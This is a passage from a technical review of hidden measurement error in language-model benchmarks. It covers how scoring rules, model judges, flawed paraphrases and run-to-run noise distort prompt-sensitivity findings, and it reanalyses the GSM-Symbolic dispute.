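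*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the theory to real data. One analysis covers 200 MMLU questions, four wordings, three models and three temperatures, with eight runs of each combination. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the wordings, and all the terms involving wording together accounted for 2.7% of the variance.

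That seems to contradict the figure of about one half from Brittlebench, but the two percentages have different denominators. Messing divides the variance of the overall average, in which noise and flips on single questions almost disappear. Romanou and colleagues divide the variance of individual answers, in which each flip counts in full. The 2.7% is relevant to someone who wants a reliable benchmark score, and the half is closer to the concern of someone who asks one question. (Messing cites the Brittlebench figure as showing that prompt changes "explain near half of performance variance", without mentioning that it is an upper bound.)

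Messing also tested a fifth wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded it because it changed the answer format. Including this one prompt and marking its unfinished responses wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%.

If wordings are treated as a random sample, testing one wording on more questions reduces uncertainty only up to a point. Suppose the true accuracies of different wordings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a researcher tests one wording on 10,000 questions and gets 70% right. The usual 95% interval extends 0.9 points on either side, but an interval for average accuracy over all wordings would extend about 3 points, and no number of extra questions would bring that below 2.9. Messing also found that the usual intervals were too narrow in a simulation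 based on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of responses. With 2,000 comparisons scored by one judge model and one prompt, the usual 95% intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) build a procedure on the same idea. The researcher defines a set of acceptable prompts, such as all combinations of certain instructions, option labels and worked examples, and draws prompts from it at random with equal probability. By default, the sample is large enough if its mean and variance are within 0.01 of the values for the whole set with 90% confidence. To find that size, Lior and colleagues first test a reference model on 100 draws and check how quickly the results from smaller subsets stabilize.

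Drawing prompts at random from a declared space lets researchers estimate average performance over that space with a known margin of error, which hand-picked prompts don't allow. Random sampling doesn't guarantee that the space is the right one. Real users don't choose among prompts with equal probability, and a space that includes different worked examples will give a different estimate from one that varies only punctuation.

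The procedure also counts run-to-run noise as prompt variation if each draw is a single sampled run. On a benchmark of 200 questions where 20% of answers change in correctness between reruns, scores have a standard deviation of 2.2 points even if wording has no effect, and the researcher would still need about 14 draws to estimate the mean to within a point. Lior and colleagues made an initial comparison of greedy decoding and sampling for GPT-4o but left the influence of decoding to future work.

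### Why accurate models and prompts look more stable

Researchers who find that better prompts or better models vary less need to check whether this is partly due to higher accuracy alone. The run part of the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when a model is right 70% of the time, 0.09 at 90% and 0.03 at 97%. A prompt that raises accuracy from 70% to 90% will therefore usually reduce the variation between runs. At 90% accuracy, the flip rate between reruns can't exceed 18%, compared with 42% at 70%.

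The size of a wording effect in percentage points also depends on how often the model is right. If p is the probability of a correct answer, it is useful to measure the effect in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because equal steps on that scale correspond to smaller changes in p near 0 or 1. A difference of 0.5 in log-odds between two wordings is about 12 points for a model that is right around 60% of the time, but only 2.4 points for one that is right around 95% of the time. Measured in points, the second model would look five times as robust, even though the wording had the same effect on both in log-odds.

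In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5 with and without step-by-step reasoning on prompts with typos, missing words and extra spaces. Reasoning reduced the average drop in accuracy from 2.79 points to 2.38, and they conclude that it slightly mitigates brittleness. But reasoning also raised accuracy on the unaltered prompts from 92.0% to 93.0%. The alterations raised the error rate from 8.0% to 10.8% without reasoning and from 7.0% to 9.4% with it. Both are increases of about a third, and the changes in log-odds are 0.33 and 0.32. The smaller drop is therefore almost exactly what the higher starting accuracy would predict, and there is little sign that reasoning also made Claude more robust to the alterations.

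Greater accuracy can also bring real stability, if a better prompt makes the model answer consistently on questions where its answers had varied. Showing this would require comparing prompts at the same accuracy, or finding fewer flips than the rise in accuracy predicts. Where scores are not close to the limit of the scale, a higher-scoring prompt can also produce more variation between runs. In Haase and colleagues' data, the "most creative person" prompt had the highest average originality, at 3.89 out of 5, and the typical standard deviation between runs rose from 0.08 with the original prompt to 0.12.

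## Checking the scoring rule and the rewordings themselves

More questions and more runs reduce chance errors, but a faulty scoring rule or paraphrase causes the same error every time. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly under two wordings, but the second wording leads it to phrase a quarter of its answers in a way the scoring program can't parse. If those answers are right as often as the rest, the program will report 80% for the first wording and 60% for the second. A rerun will give the same two scores, and a larger benchmark will only make the gap more statistically significant. If a paraphrase reverses the correct answer but the answer key stays the same, the program will mark correct responses to the paraphrase wrong in every run. Someone has to read the outputs and the prompts to find these problems.

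### Three ways to score the same output

Log-likelihood scoring is one of the most common methods for multiple-choice tests, according to *Mind the Gap* (2025). The prompt ends with a cue such as "Answer:", and the software compares the probabilities of the option letters as the next token. The software counts the most probable letter as the model's choice, even if the model would have written something else. The result can also depend on details of the software, such as whether it treats the space before the letter as a separate token, which varies between studies.

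Pattern matching searches the written output for a string such as "answer is B". Prefix matching, its strict version, checks only the start of the output. In the third method, a second model judges whether the output matches the reference answer.

Suppose a test asks which planet has the shortest year and offers A) Venus, B) Mercury, C) Earth and D) Mars. The model writes, "Mercury takes only 88 days to orbit the Sun, so its year is the shortest."

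- Log-likelihood scoring looks at the first token. The model gave "Mercury" a probability of 95%, "A" 0.3% and "B" 0.2%, so the software records A, which is wrong.
- Pattern matching finds no option letter and records no answer, which most benchmarks count as wrong.
- The judge marks the answer correct.

If another template leads the model to write just "B", all three methods will mark it correct. The first two would then report a flip between templates, though the model chose Mercury both times.

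*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores a real response from Qwen3-32B with five pattern-matching rules, only one of which extracts the answer correctly. One rule matched nothing. Another missed the final answer because of its mathematical formatting and extracted an earlier one from the model's reasoning. A third matched the option's text but not its letter, and a fourth mistook the "C" in a unit of measurement for option C.

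These differences can be larger than most reported prompt effects. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B scored 3.3% under a strict rule and 89.6% under a more tolerant rule applied to the same outputs. It led a much smaller model by 6 points under the tolerant rule but trailed it by 52 points under a third rule. Jo and colleagues did not vary the wording in this comparison, so the differences come from the scoring alone.

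This problem affects some models more than others. In *ABCD* (2026), the main pattern worked on over 95% of outputs for most models but only 70–80% for two DeepSeek models, mainly because those two left out spaces.

The problem is worse when the scoring rule changes along with the prompt. *Composition Collapse* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B 122 questions in three formats and got the same answer in all three on only 24. Two formats asked for the answer inside a tag that a program could find. The third had no tag, so the researchers took the last line of the output as the answer. They acknowledge that this added noise, so the count of 24 can't show how often the model's answer changed.

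### A model judge in place of letter probabilities

Hua and colleagues tested whether scoring explains much of the prompt sensitivity in the literature. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, using greedy decoding, and compared conventional scoring with scoring by a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional method was log-likelihood scoring, which they used for the four open models.

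The effect was large on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Switching to the judge also raised the average rank correlation between templates, which measures how consistently they rank the four open models, from 0.30 to 0.92.

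The low score of 0.25 is what random guessing among four options would give. A standard deviation of 0.28 is close to the largest possible for that range, so the scores must have clustered near the two ends. For example, three templates at 0.25 and nine at 0.90 would produce it. This looks more like a scoring failure on a few templates than a gradual response to wording. Four of the 12 templates numbered the options instead of lettering them, so their labels might not have matched the ones the software was scoring, but the paper doesn't give results for each template.

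The comparison changes more than the scoring rule, because log-likelihood scoring uses probabilities computed before the model writes anything, while the judge scores a finished answer. The result shows that letter probabilities were a poor guide to what Gemma-2 would write. The judge's figure is the relevant one for someone who uses the model's written answers.

A careful scoring rule can work as well as a judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional scorer already simplified expressions and checked whether they were mathematically equivalent. Switching to the judge barely changed the variation between templates, and the rank correlation stayed at 0.96.

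Hua and colleagues also tested two older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation across paraphrased prompts from 0.141 to 0.018 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. This matters for the FormatSpread results because Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 models and scored answers using option probabilities and prefix matching, the two methods in question.

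### Checking a range against a standard deviation

Hua and colleagues write that Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by only 0.17 under the judge, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The two numbers can't both be right. For 12 scores with range R, the standard deviation is smallest when one score is at the top, one is at the bottom and the other ten are halfway between. The variance is then 2(R/2)²/12, or R²/24, so the range is at most √24, or about 4.9, times the standard deviation. A standard deviation of 0.005 therefore limits the range to about 0.025.

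A range of 0.17 would need a standard deviation of at least 0.035. The paper's table gives 0.0046 for this judge and 0.0048 for a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, so the range is probably a misprint, perhaps for 0.017. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, but quoting the range would overstate the remaining sensitivity about tenfold.

A more important discrepancy in the same table involves Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose standard deviation across templates was 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged its answers and 0.020 when it judged its own. Changing the judge therefore quadrupled the model's apparent sensitivity, although the paper describes the two judges as consistent.

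### What remains after better scoring

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. The table compares their rank correlations for the same models under both scoring methods. The last column shows the share of questions that one model got right with some templates and wrong with others, as judged by human graders who checked its answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

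| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional scoring | Rank correlation, model judge | Questions whose correctness varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 14% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 20% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 48% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 34% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 32% |
| SimpleQA | not available | 0.81 | 12% |

There is strong evidence that log-likelihood scoring exaggerated the swings in average accuracy on ARC-Challenge, but the evidence for stable rankings is weaker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the paper highlights a correlation of 0.90 under the judge, but that figure includes three commercial models that conventional scoring left out. For the four open models scored both ways, the correlation rises only to 0.50.

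Hua and colleagues' conclusion from the human grades, that templates have minimal impact on correctness, is weakest for individual answers. Correctness varied on 7 of the 50 ARC-Challenge questions and 24 of the 50 GPQA Diamond questions. With so few questions, the 95% intervals for these proportions are wide, about 7% to 26% for ARC-Challenge and 35% to 61% for GPQA Diamond.

Those figures count any change across 12 templates, so they are higher than the flip rate between two. The paper's agreement statistic, Fleiss' kappa (κ), gives an estimate of the pairwise rate. If a share p of a model's answers are correct overall, two templates disagree on a share (1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p) of questions. For ARC-Challenge, κ is 0.765, so if Gemma-2 got about 90% of the 50 questions right, two templates disagreed on about 4%. For GPQA Diamond, κ is 0.671, so the rate is at most about 16%, whatever the accuracy.

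There was no control that reran the same prompt to show how many answers would have changed anyway. By the earlier calculation, a model that gives its usual answer 99% of the time would vary on 11% of questions over 12 runs of an unchanged prompt. A model that does so 95% of the time would vary on 46%. These rates are close to the observed figures. Gemma-2 used greedy decoding, so the templates probably did cause its answers to change, but they may have shifted the underlying probabilities only slightly.

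Grading errors can also be mistaken for changes in correctness. If one grade in 100 were wrong, about 11% of questions would show at least one false change across 12 templates. Such errors are unlikely to matter much for the multiple-choice benchmarks, where the graders agreed closely with each other and with the judge, but they may matter for NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, because agreement was noticeably lower there.

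### Judges that hide differences

A lenient judge can make a model look robust by accepting its wrong answers. Suppose a judge accepts a share s of right answers and a share w of wrong ones. If true accuracy is p, the measured accuracy is sp + w(1 − p), so any true difference in accuracy between two wordings is multiplied by s − w. If the judge accepts 98% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a true 10-point difference would appear as 5.8 points.

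This happened in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026), which compared languages. The judge accepted 66.0% of a sample of multiple-choice answers, while human reviewers accepted 37.9%. Under the judge, models were 3.8 points more accurate on English questions than on Hindi ones. When the researchers checked the chosen letter instead, the gap was 19.8 points. If the judge's error rates had been the same in both languages, it would have shown a gap about half the true size. The gap it showed was smaller than that, so it was probably also more lenient on Hindi questions. On free-text answers, the judge was too strict, accepting 6 to 8 points fewer than the reviewers.

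Jo and colleagues found even larger errors in both directions on TriviaQA questions. As a judge, Qwen3-32B rejected 43 of 51 answers that people considered right, while a Llama-based reasoning model accepted 64 of 70 that people considered wrong. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that rule-based scoring underestimates models' performance and that models used to extract answers make systematic errors.

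Judges can be sensitive to wording too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two judges to choose the better response in each pair, using two equivalent sets of instructions. Each judge's majority preference was the same under both sets on only 7 or 8 of 10 questions. Ten questions are too few to give a precise rate, and choosing the better response is harder than comparing an answer with a reference.

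These failures don't undermine the ARC-Challenge result from Hua and colleagues, because their judge agreed almost perfectly with people on the answers they checked. Still, they show why a paper that replaces a scoring rule with a judge needs to compare a sample of the judge's decisions with human decisions for each benchmark, and preferably for each wording.

### When ignoring the format is a real fault

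Forgiving scoring also hides failures that matter to people who feed a model's answers into other software. If a prompt asks for a single letter and the model writes a paragraph, a person can find the answer but the next program may fail. For that use, an answer in the wrong format is wrong, so prompt sensitivity that disappears when a judge scores the answers is still a practical problem.

*The Constraint Tax* (2026) measured this problem in small models that had to answer in JSON, a standard data format. The models gave the right answer in 19.7% of cases, but only about 12% of their outputs were both right and valid JSON, so about two fifths of the correct answers were unusable. Forcing the models to write valid JSON didn't solve the problem, because the share of correct answers fell to 11.0%.

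*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated wrong answers from formatting errors by looking for the right answer even when the format was wrong. On MATH-500, rules still missed correct answers inside unfamiliar markup, so the paper used a judge, which reduced the apparent loss of accuracy from formatting. Asking for structured output still lowered the average accuracy of all six open models, by 1 to 7 points. In 144 paired comparisons, including some that forced the model to follow the format, accuracy fell significantly in 72 and rose significantly in 4. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results, split evenly between rises and falls.

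So better scoring removes some but not all of the effect of a format request, at least in these open models. Three of the four commercial models did slightly better on average with a format request than without one. Asking for JSON adds an instruction rather than just rewording the prompt, so these results don't measure wording effects directly.

The evidence conflicts for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of those commercial models. Lee and colleagues found that asking for JSON raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by about a point. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), which used a harder set of problems, its accuracy was 80.7% with a detailed prose prompt and 52.5% with an equally detailed JSON prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 0.3 points. The figures are averages of three runs, so run-to-run noise can't explain a 28-point drop. The problems, the prompts or the scoring rule might explain it, and scoring both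 sets of outputs with the same rule would help narrow down the cause.

### How often generated paraphrases change the question

Researchers usually ask a language model to write their paraphrases, and the quality varies widely. For *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), people checked 50 paraphrases from each of three models. GPT-OSS 20B preserved the meaning in 96% of its paraphrases, Qwen3 4B in 78% and Gemma 3 27B in 62%.

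By contrast, *AgentRobustBench* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to rate rewritten instructions for software tools and, in its most demanding category, found none that changed the meaning. That category included about 50 pairs, so the true rate of changed meanings could still be around 6%. The paper warns that rewriting "standard deviation" as "variance measure" can shift the meaning, and a model judge might not reliably notice this.

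Even a low error rate matters when a study counts any disagreement among several paraphrases. If 4% of paraphrases are faulty and each question has eight, about 28% of questions will include at least one faulty version.

### Faulty paraphrases in FormInv and MathCheck

*FormInv* tests whether models recognise a theorem when it is worded differently. The researchers took true statements from Mathlib, a library of theorems that the proof checker Lean has verified. GPT-4o reworded each one in up to eight ways, for example by replacing a term with its definition or turning an inequality around. Nine models then judged whether each version was true.

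Some paraphrases turned true statements into false ones. In one theorem, a number that divides two others also divides their sum. GPT-4o rewrote this as "a number divides the sum of two numbers exactly when it divides each." But 2 divides 1 + 1 without dividing 1, so a model that correctly called the new statement false lost a mark. Another paraphrase changed "zero divides n" into "n is divided by zero", which has a different meaning and is undefined.

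Two human annotators examined 15 paraphrases that changed logical connectives such as "if and only if", and found that 7 (47%) were wrong. With only 15 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 70%. The annotators' initial agreement was moderate, and they settled their differences by discussion. Removing these seven paraphrases cut the models' average failure rate on connective paraphrases from 22.2% to about 11%, so around half of that apparent sensitivity came from faulty paraphrases.

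The researchers also developed an automatic check that flags a paraphrase if at least six of the nine models answer the original correctly but the paraphrase incorrectly. It flagged all seven faulty connective paraphrases. They then applied a four-model version to *MathCheck*, a published benchmark of school mathematics problems, and flagged 4 of its 129 groups (3.1%).

The check can't distinguish a faulty paraphrase from one that most models misread. In one flagged group, "0.5 hours" a day became "30 minutes" a day, and the models answered 2,100 instead of 35. Since 2,100 minutes is 35 hours, the paraphrase may only have left the expected unit unclear. In another group, three models given a long-winded rewording calculated the wrong distance, but GPT-4o gave the expected answer. Removing that group might hide a real weakness in the other three.

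*FormInv* reports that removing the four groups moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. The percentages imply that GPT-4o originally had 122 consistently correct groups, Claude Haiku 121 and DeepSeek V3 120. GPT-4o had answered three of the removed groups correctly, so it dropped to 119, while the other two models lost none. Gaps of one or two groups are too small to establish a ranking, either before or after the removal.

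The automatic check also misses faulty wording that models interpret as the author intended. When the researchers inspected 40 *MathCheck* groups by hand, they found four other errors. In one, "four times as old" became "four times more than", which strictly means five times. The models still gave the expected answers, so the error didn't inflate their flip rates. But the four errors suggest that more than 3.1% of paraphrases are faulty.

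### Requiring every version to be right

*FormInv*'s first consistency measure is the share of theorems that a model answers correctly in every version. DeepSeek V3 scored 82% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 50%, a gap of 32 points. Their average accuracies were 96.4% and 86.0%, a gap of only 10 points.

Most of the larger gap comes from requiring all seven answers to be correct. A model with an independent chance p of answering each of seven versions correctly will get all seven right with probability p⁷. For the two accuracies above, that gives 77% and 35%, a gap of 43 points even if wording has no effect. The measure therefore gives a less accurate model a much lower score, however consistent its chance of success is across wordings.

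The researchers confirmed this by shuffling each model's right and wrong marks among all the items 10,000 times. In the shuffled data, the gap between the most and least consistent models was 40.3 points, larger than the real gap. Real failures tended to cluster on the same theorems, so the models got every version of a theorem right more often than the shuffling predicted.

To correct for accuracy, *FormInv* considers only theorems that a model gets right in the original wording, and counts how many of those it gets wrong in at least one sound paraphrase. On 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording, Claude Haiku got 41.9% wrong in at least one paraphrase and DeepSeek V3 got 4.7% wrong. The paper calls this a ninefold difference, but the 4.7% is only two theorems. On a larger set with 84 such theorems, the rates were 41.7% and 9.5%, a roughly fourfold difference.

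Keeping only theorems the model first answered correctly removes those it doesn't know, but one correct answer is weak evidence that the model knows a theorem. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each version of a theorem. It will usually answer the first version correctly, but it has a 47% chance of getting at least one of six paraphrases wrong by chance alone.

### Repeating the cleaned test

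To rule out such luck, the researchers sampled eight answers to every item at temperature 0.7 and called a flip systematic if at most two of the eight answers to a paraphrase were right. A model with a 90% chance of being right on each answer would score that low only about once in 40,000 sets of eight, and one with a 75% chance about once in 240. A model with a 50% chance would score that low 14% of the time, so the rule can still mistake chance for a systematic flip on theorems that a model gets right about half the time.

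| Model | Flipped at all | Systematically flipped | 95% interval for systematic flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 35.4% | 22.9% to 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.8% | 10.6% | 2.1% to 19.1% |

Nearly all the flips were systematic. The percentages match 18 and 17 of 48 theorems for Haiku, and 6 and 5 of 47 for Sonnet, so the columns differ by one theorem for each model. This is good evidence that rewording substantially changed Haiku's chance of accepting some theorems, and that neither sampling noise nor the faulty paraphrases the audit caught can explain the change. The estimate of how often this happens is much less precise. Haiku clearly did worse than the others, but the intervals for most of the remaining models overlap too much to rank them.

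Some flips may still reflect ambiguity in the original theorem. Sonnet agreed that the square root of any real number is at least zero, but disagreed that zero is less than or equal to the square root of any real number. Lean defines the square root of a negative number as zero, which makes the statement true. In ordinary mathematics, a negative number has no real square root, so either answer is defensible. Sonnet's inconsistency may only have been about which convention applied.

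The models that don't reason before answering also had a limit of 20 tokens, enough for little more than "true" or "false". They might be more consistent if they could work through the statement first, though reasoning didn't eliminate the problem for DeepSeek R1. It flipped on 18.4% of the theorems it knew (interval 8.2% to 30.6%), but that result comes from a single run, so some of the flips may be due to chance.

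## What happened when published claims were retested

Since 2024, several groups have rerun or reanalysed well-known results with checks like those described above. The longest dispute is over *GSM-Symbolic*, where the two sides disagreed about the statistics and what the results were supposed to prove.

### The drop in accuracy on GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 test sets of 100 problems, then ran 25 models on them, nearly all with greedy decoding. For 22 of the models, the average score on the variants was lower than the score on the original problems. They suggested that some of the originals had leaked into the models' training data, and hypothesised that the models imitate solutions they have seen rather than reason.

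Changing the numbers in a problem changes its answer and may make the arithmetic harder, so the variants are not strictly rewordings. In the version closest to a rewording, which changed only the names, the original scores were much nearer to the middle of the variants' scores.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasized how much scores varied between sets. Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. Ranges of about this size are normal given the models' standard deviations of 3.0 and 3.4 points, because the highest and lowest of 50 normally distributed scores are expected to be about 4.5 standard deviations apart.

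The standard deviation is more informative. Each set contains one variant of every problem. If a model solves a share p of a problem's variants, the variance of its score on a set is the average of p(1 − p) across problems, divided by the number of problems, 100. For Gemma2-9B, that average is about 0.09, so two variants of the same problem would differ in correctness about 18% of the time. Little of this variation can be run-to-run noise, but it could come from harder numbers as well as new names.

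### Three ways to test the same gap

Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to show that the drop was statistically significant. The test checks whether the average of the 50 variant scores differs from a fixed number, in this case the model's score on the 100 originals. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that this score has its own question-sampling error, which the t-test ignores. Generating more variants would therefore make almost any gap look certain, even though there would still be only 100 originals.

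When Ivanova and colleagues instead treated the originals and the variants as two separate samples, only four of the 25 models had significantly different scores on the two. Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 did worse on the variants, and Llama3-8b did better.

Their test overcorrects by treating the two samples as unrelated, although every variant shares a template with one of the originals and could be paired with it. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked the results for individual problems that a better test would need, but the published standard deviations allow a rough version. If the originals were another draw from the same templates, their score should be typical of the 50 variant scores. The table shows the results of all three approaches for Gemma2-9B, which scored 87.0% on the originals and 79.1% on the variants.

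| How the test treats the original score | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| As an exact number | 0.4 points | 19 |
| As one more draw from the same templates | 3.0 points | 2.6 |
| As a sample of unrelated problems | 4.1 points | 1.9 |

The drop looks beyond doubt in the first row and is just short of significance in the last. The middle row gives moderate evidence of a real drop for this model.

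Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a true reasoner who can solve a problem should solve every version of it, so it is a mistake to model success as a coin toss with a fixed probability. They add that extensive statistical testing would contribute little to the paper's main point, but that they should have stated their assumptions more clearly from the start.

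The reply supports a different claim from the one in dispute. If the standard is perfect consistency, the 18% disagreement between variants is enough to show that Gemma2-9B falls short, without any test of the drop. But a model that makes occasional arithmetic slips would also fall short, and it would be as likely to make them on the originals as on equally hard variants. The claim that models do worse on the variants is about average performance, so it needs a test that allows for the uncertainty in both scores.

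The two sides also disagreed about why scores varied more between sets when the problems had extra clauses. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that pattern matching was getting harder. Ivanova and colleagues called it a trivial consequence of lower accuracy, because the variance of a score rises as accuracy falls towards 50%. Lower accuracy explains only part of the increase. With two extra clauses, Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 41.8%, which should have raised the standard deviation by about a fifth, but it doubled from 3.0 to 6.0 points. With 100 independent problems at that accuracy, the expected standard deviation can't exceed 4.9 points, so something else probably contributed, perhaps smaller test sets.

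### A mixed model with a difficulty for each problem

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models, which gave them results for individual problems. They analysed these results with a *mixed model*, a statistical model that gives each template its own level of difficulty (the "random effects") and estimates a single shift that applies to all the variants (the "fixed effect"). The mixed model compares each original with its own 50 variants, so a template that is hard in every version provides no evidence of a drop.

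Długosz and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the 100 templates 2,000 times. They kept each template's original and variants together because these are not independent of each other.

The shift was statistically significant in eight of the 20 models. The table shows it as an odds ratio, where 0.5 means the odds of a correct answer are half as high on a variant as on its original. The last two columns come from a second version of the analysis that adjusts for the size of the numbers in each problem.

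| Model | Drop in accuracy | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, allowing for numbers | p-value, allowing for numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 20.3 points | 0.23 | 0.31 | < 0.001 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 8.5 points | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.207 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 8.2 points | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.133 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 7.9 points | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 7.6 points | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.239 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.6 points | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.013 |
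| Gemma-2b | 7.0 points | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| Mathstral-7B | 6.9 points | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.046 |

With 20 tests at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop remained significant.

The other models may also have gotten worse. Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 7.1 points with a p-value of 0.078, while Mathstral lost 6.9 points with a p-value of 0.042, so nearly identical drops were on opposite sides of the significance threshold. For the largest model, Gemma-2-27b-it, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.14 to 1.81, which is compatible with a large drop, no drop or an improvement.

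The study's weak point is that it used only 100 original problems. Even when the score on these is compared with scores on variants of the same problems, its standard error is about 3 points for a typical model. The study therefore had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 8 or 9 points, but most of the estimated drops were smaller. Generating more variants would hardly reduce the standard error.

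Lower scores in 19 of 20 models are also less convincing than 19 heads in 20 coin tosses, because all the models answered the same 100 original problems. If those problems happened to be slightly easier than their variants, every model would tend to do worse on the variants. Ivanova and colleagues tried to reduce the overlap between models by testing only one from each family. They found weak evidence of a general drop, with p-values of 0.047 for the largest models and 0.078 for the smallest, but those models also shared the same original problems.

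### Larger numbers in the variants

There is good evidence that the variants were harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that the range of numbers "does not increase significantly", based on the number of digits in the answers, but Długosz and colleagues compared the numbers in the questions and found a clear shift towards larger ones.

In the original problem for one template, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, for a total of 62 toys, and the task is to find the number of bouncy balls. According to Ivanova and colleagues, the template requires a total of at least 100, so it can't reproduce the original problem. One variant uses the numbers 71, 47, 30 and 238. Długosz and colleagues measured how large the numbers in each question were by adding up their base-10 logarithms, which gives 5.1 for this original and 7.4 for the variant. On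 the variant, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 added the first three numbers to get 158 instead of 148, subtracted in the wrong order and answered that the problem contained an error.

Four of the eight significant drops stopped being significant once the analysis allowed for the size of the numbers. Długosz and colleagues write that the numbers account for significance in those cases, but this does not mean that they account for the whole drop. For Gemma-2b, the odds ratio moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, while the p-value rose from 0.030 to 0.081. In log-odds, larger numbers explain about a fifth of the shift for Gemma-2b and Gemma-7b-it, two fifths for Mistral, half for Phi-3.5-mini, and none for Gemma-2-9b or Llama-3-8B.

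Ivanova and colleagues had reached a similar estimate for Phi-3.5-mini by measuring how often it made mistakes in plain addition and applying the results to the toy problem. They calculated that the model would get all three steps right 86.6% of the time with numbers like those in the original problem and 82.1% of the time with numbers like those in the template. That 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9-point drop first reported for this model, though it comes from a single template. The same calculation for Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave a gap of only 0.8 points.

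### Scores that appear twice in the original table

The rerun also casts doubt on some of the original data. In the results published by Mirzadeh and colleagues, five base models have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the variants as their instruction-tuned versions, which should behave differently. Gemma-7b and Gemma-7b-it, for example, both average 25.6% with a standard deviation of 3.25, though they scored 50% and 33% on the originals.

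When Długosz and colleagues reran the models, the instruction-tuned versions came close to their published scores, but several of the base models did not. Gemma-7b scored 47.7% on the variants, so its drop shrank from 24.4 points to 0.3. Llama-3-8B's published gain of 13.6 points became a 7.6-point drop in the rerun. Długosz and colleagues suggest that differences in model versions or small details of the prompt caused the discrepancies. A more likely explanation for the largest ones is that someone copied the instruction-tuned models' scores into the base models' rows.

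If so, two of the four significant differences that Ivanova and colleagues found, for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, come from errors in the table. The other two, for Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1, also appeared in the rerun.

### Adding an irrelevant clause

Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops in another part of *GSM-Symbolic*, where they added a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and Phi-3-mini's fell by more than 65 points from its score on the original problems. Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse with the added clauses, so chance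 can't explain the drops.

The remaining question is whether the clauses were really irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their modified problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. Together, these 945 questions produced almost the same drop as the original study.

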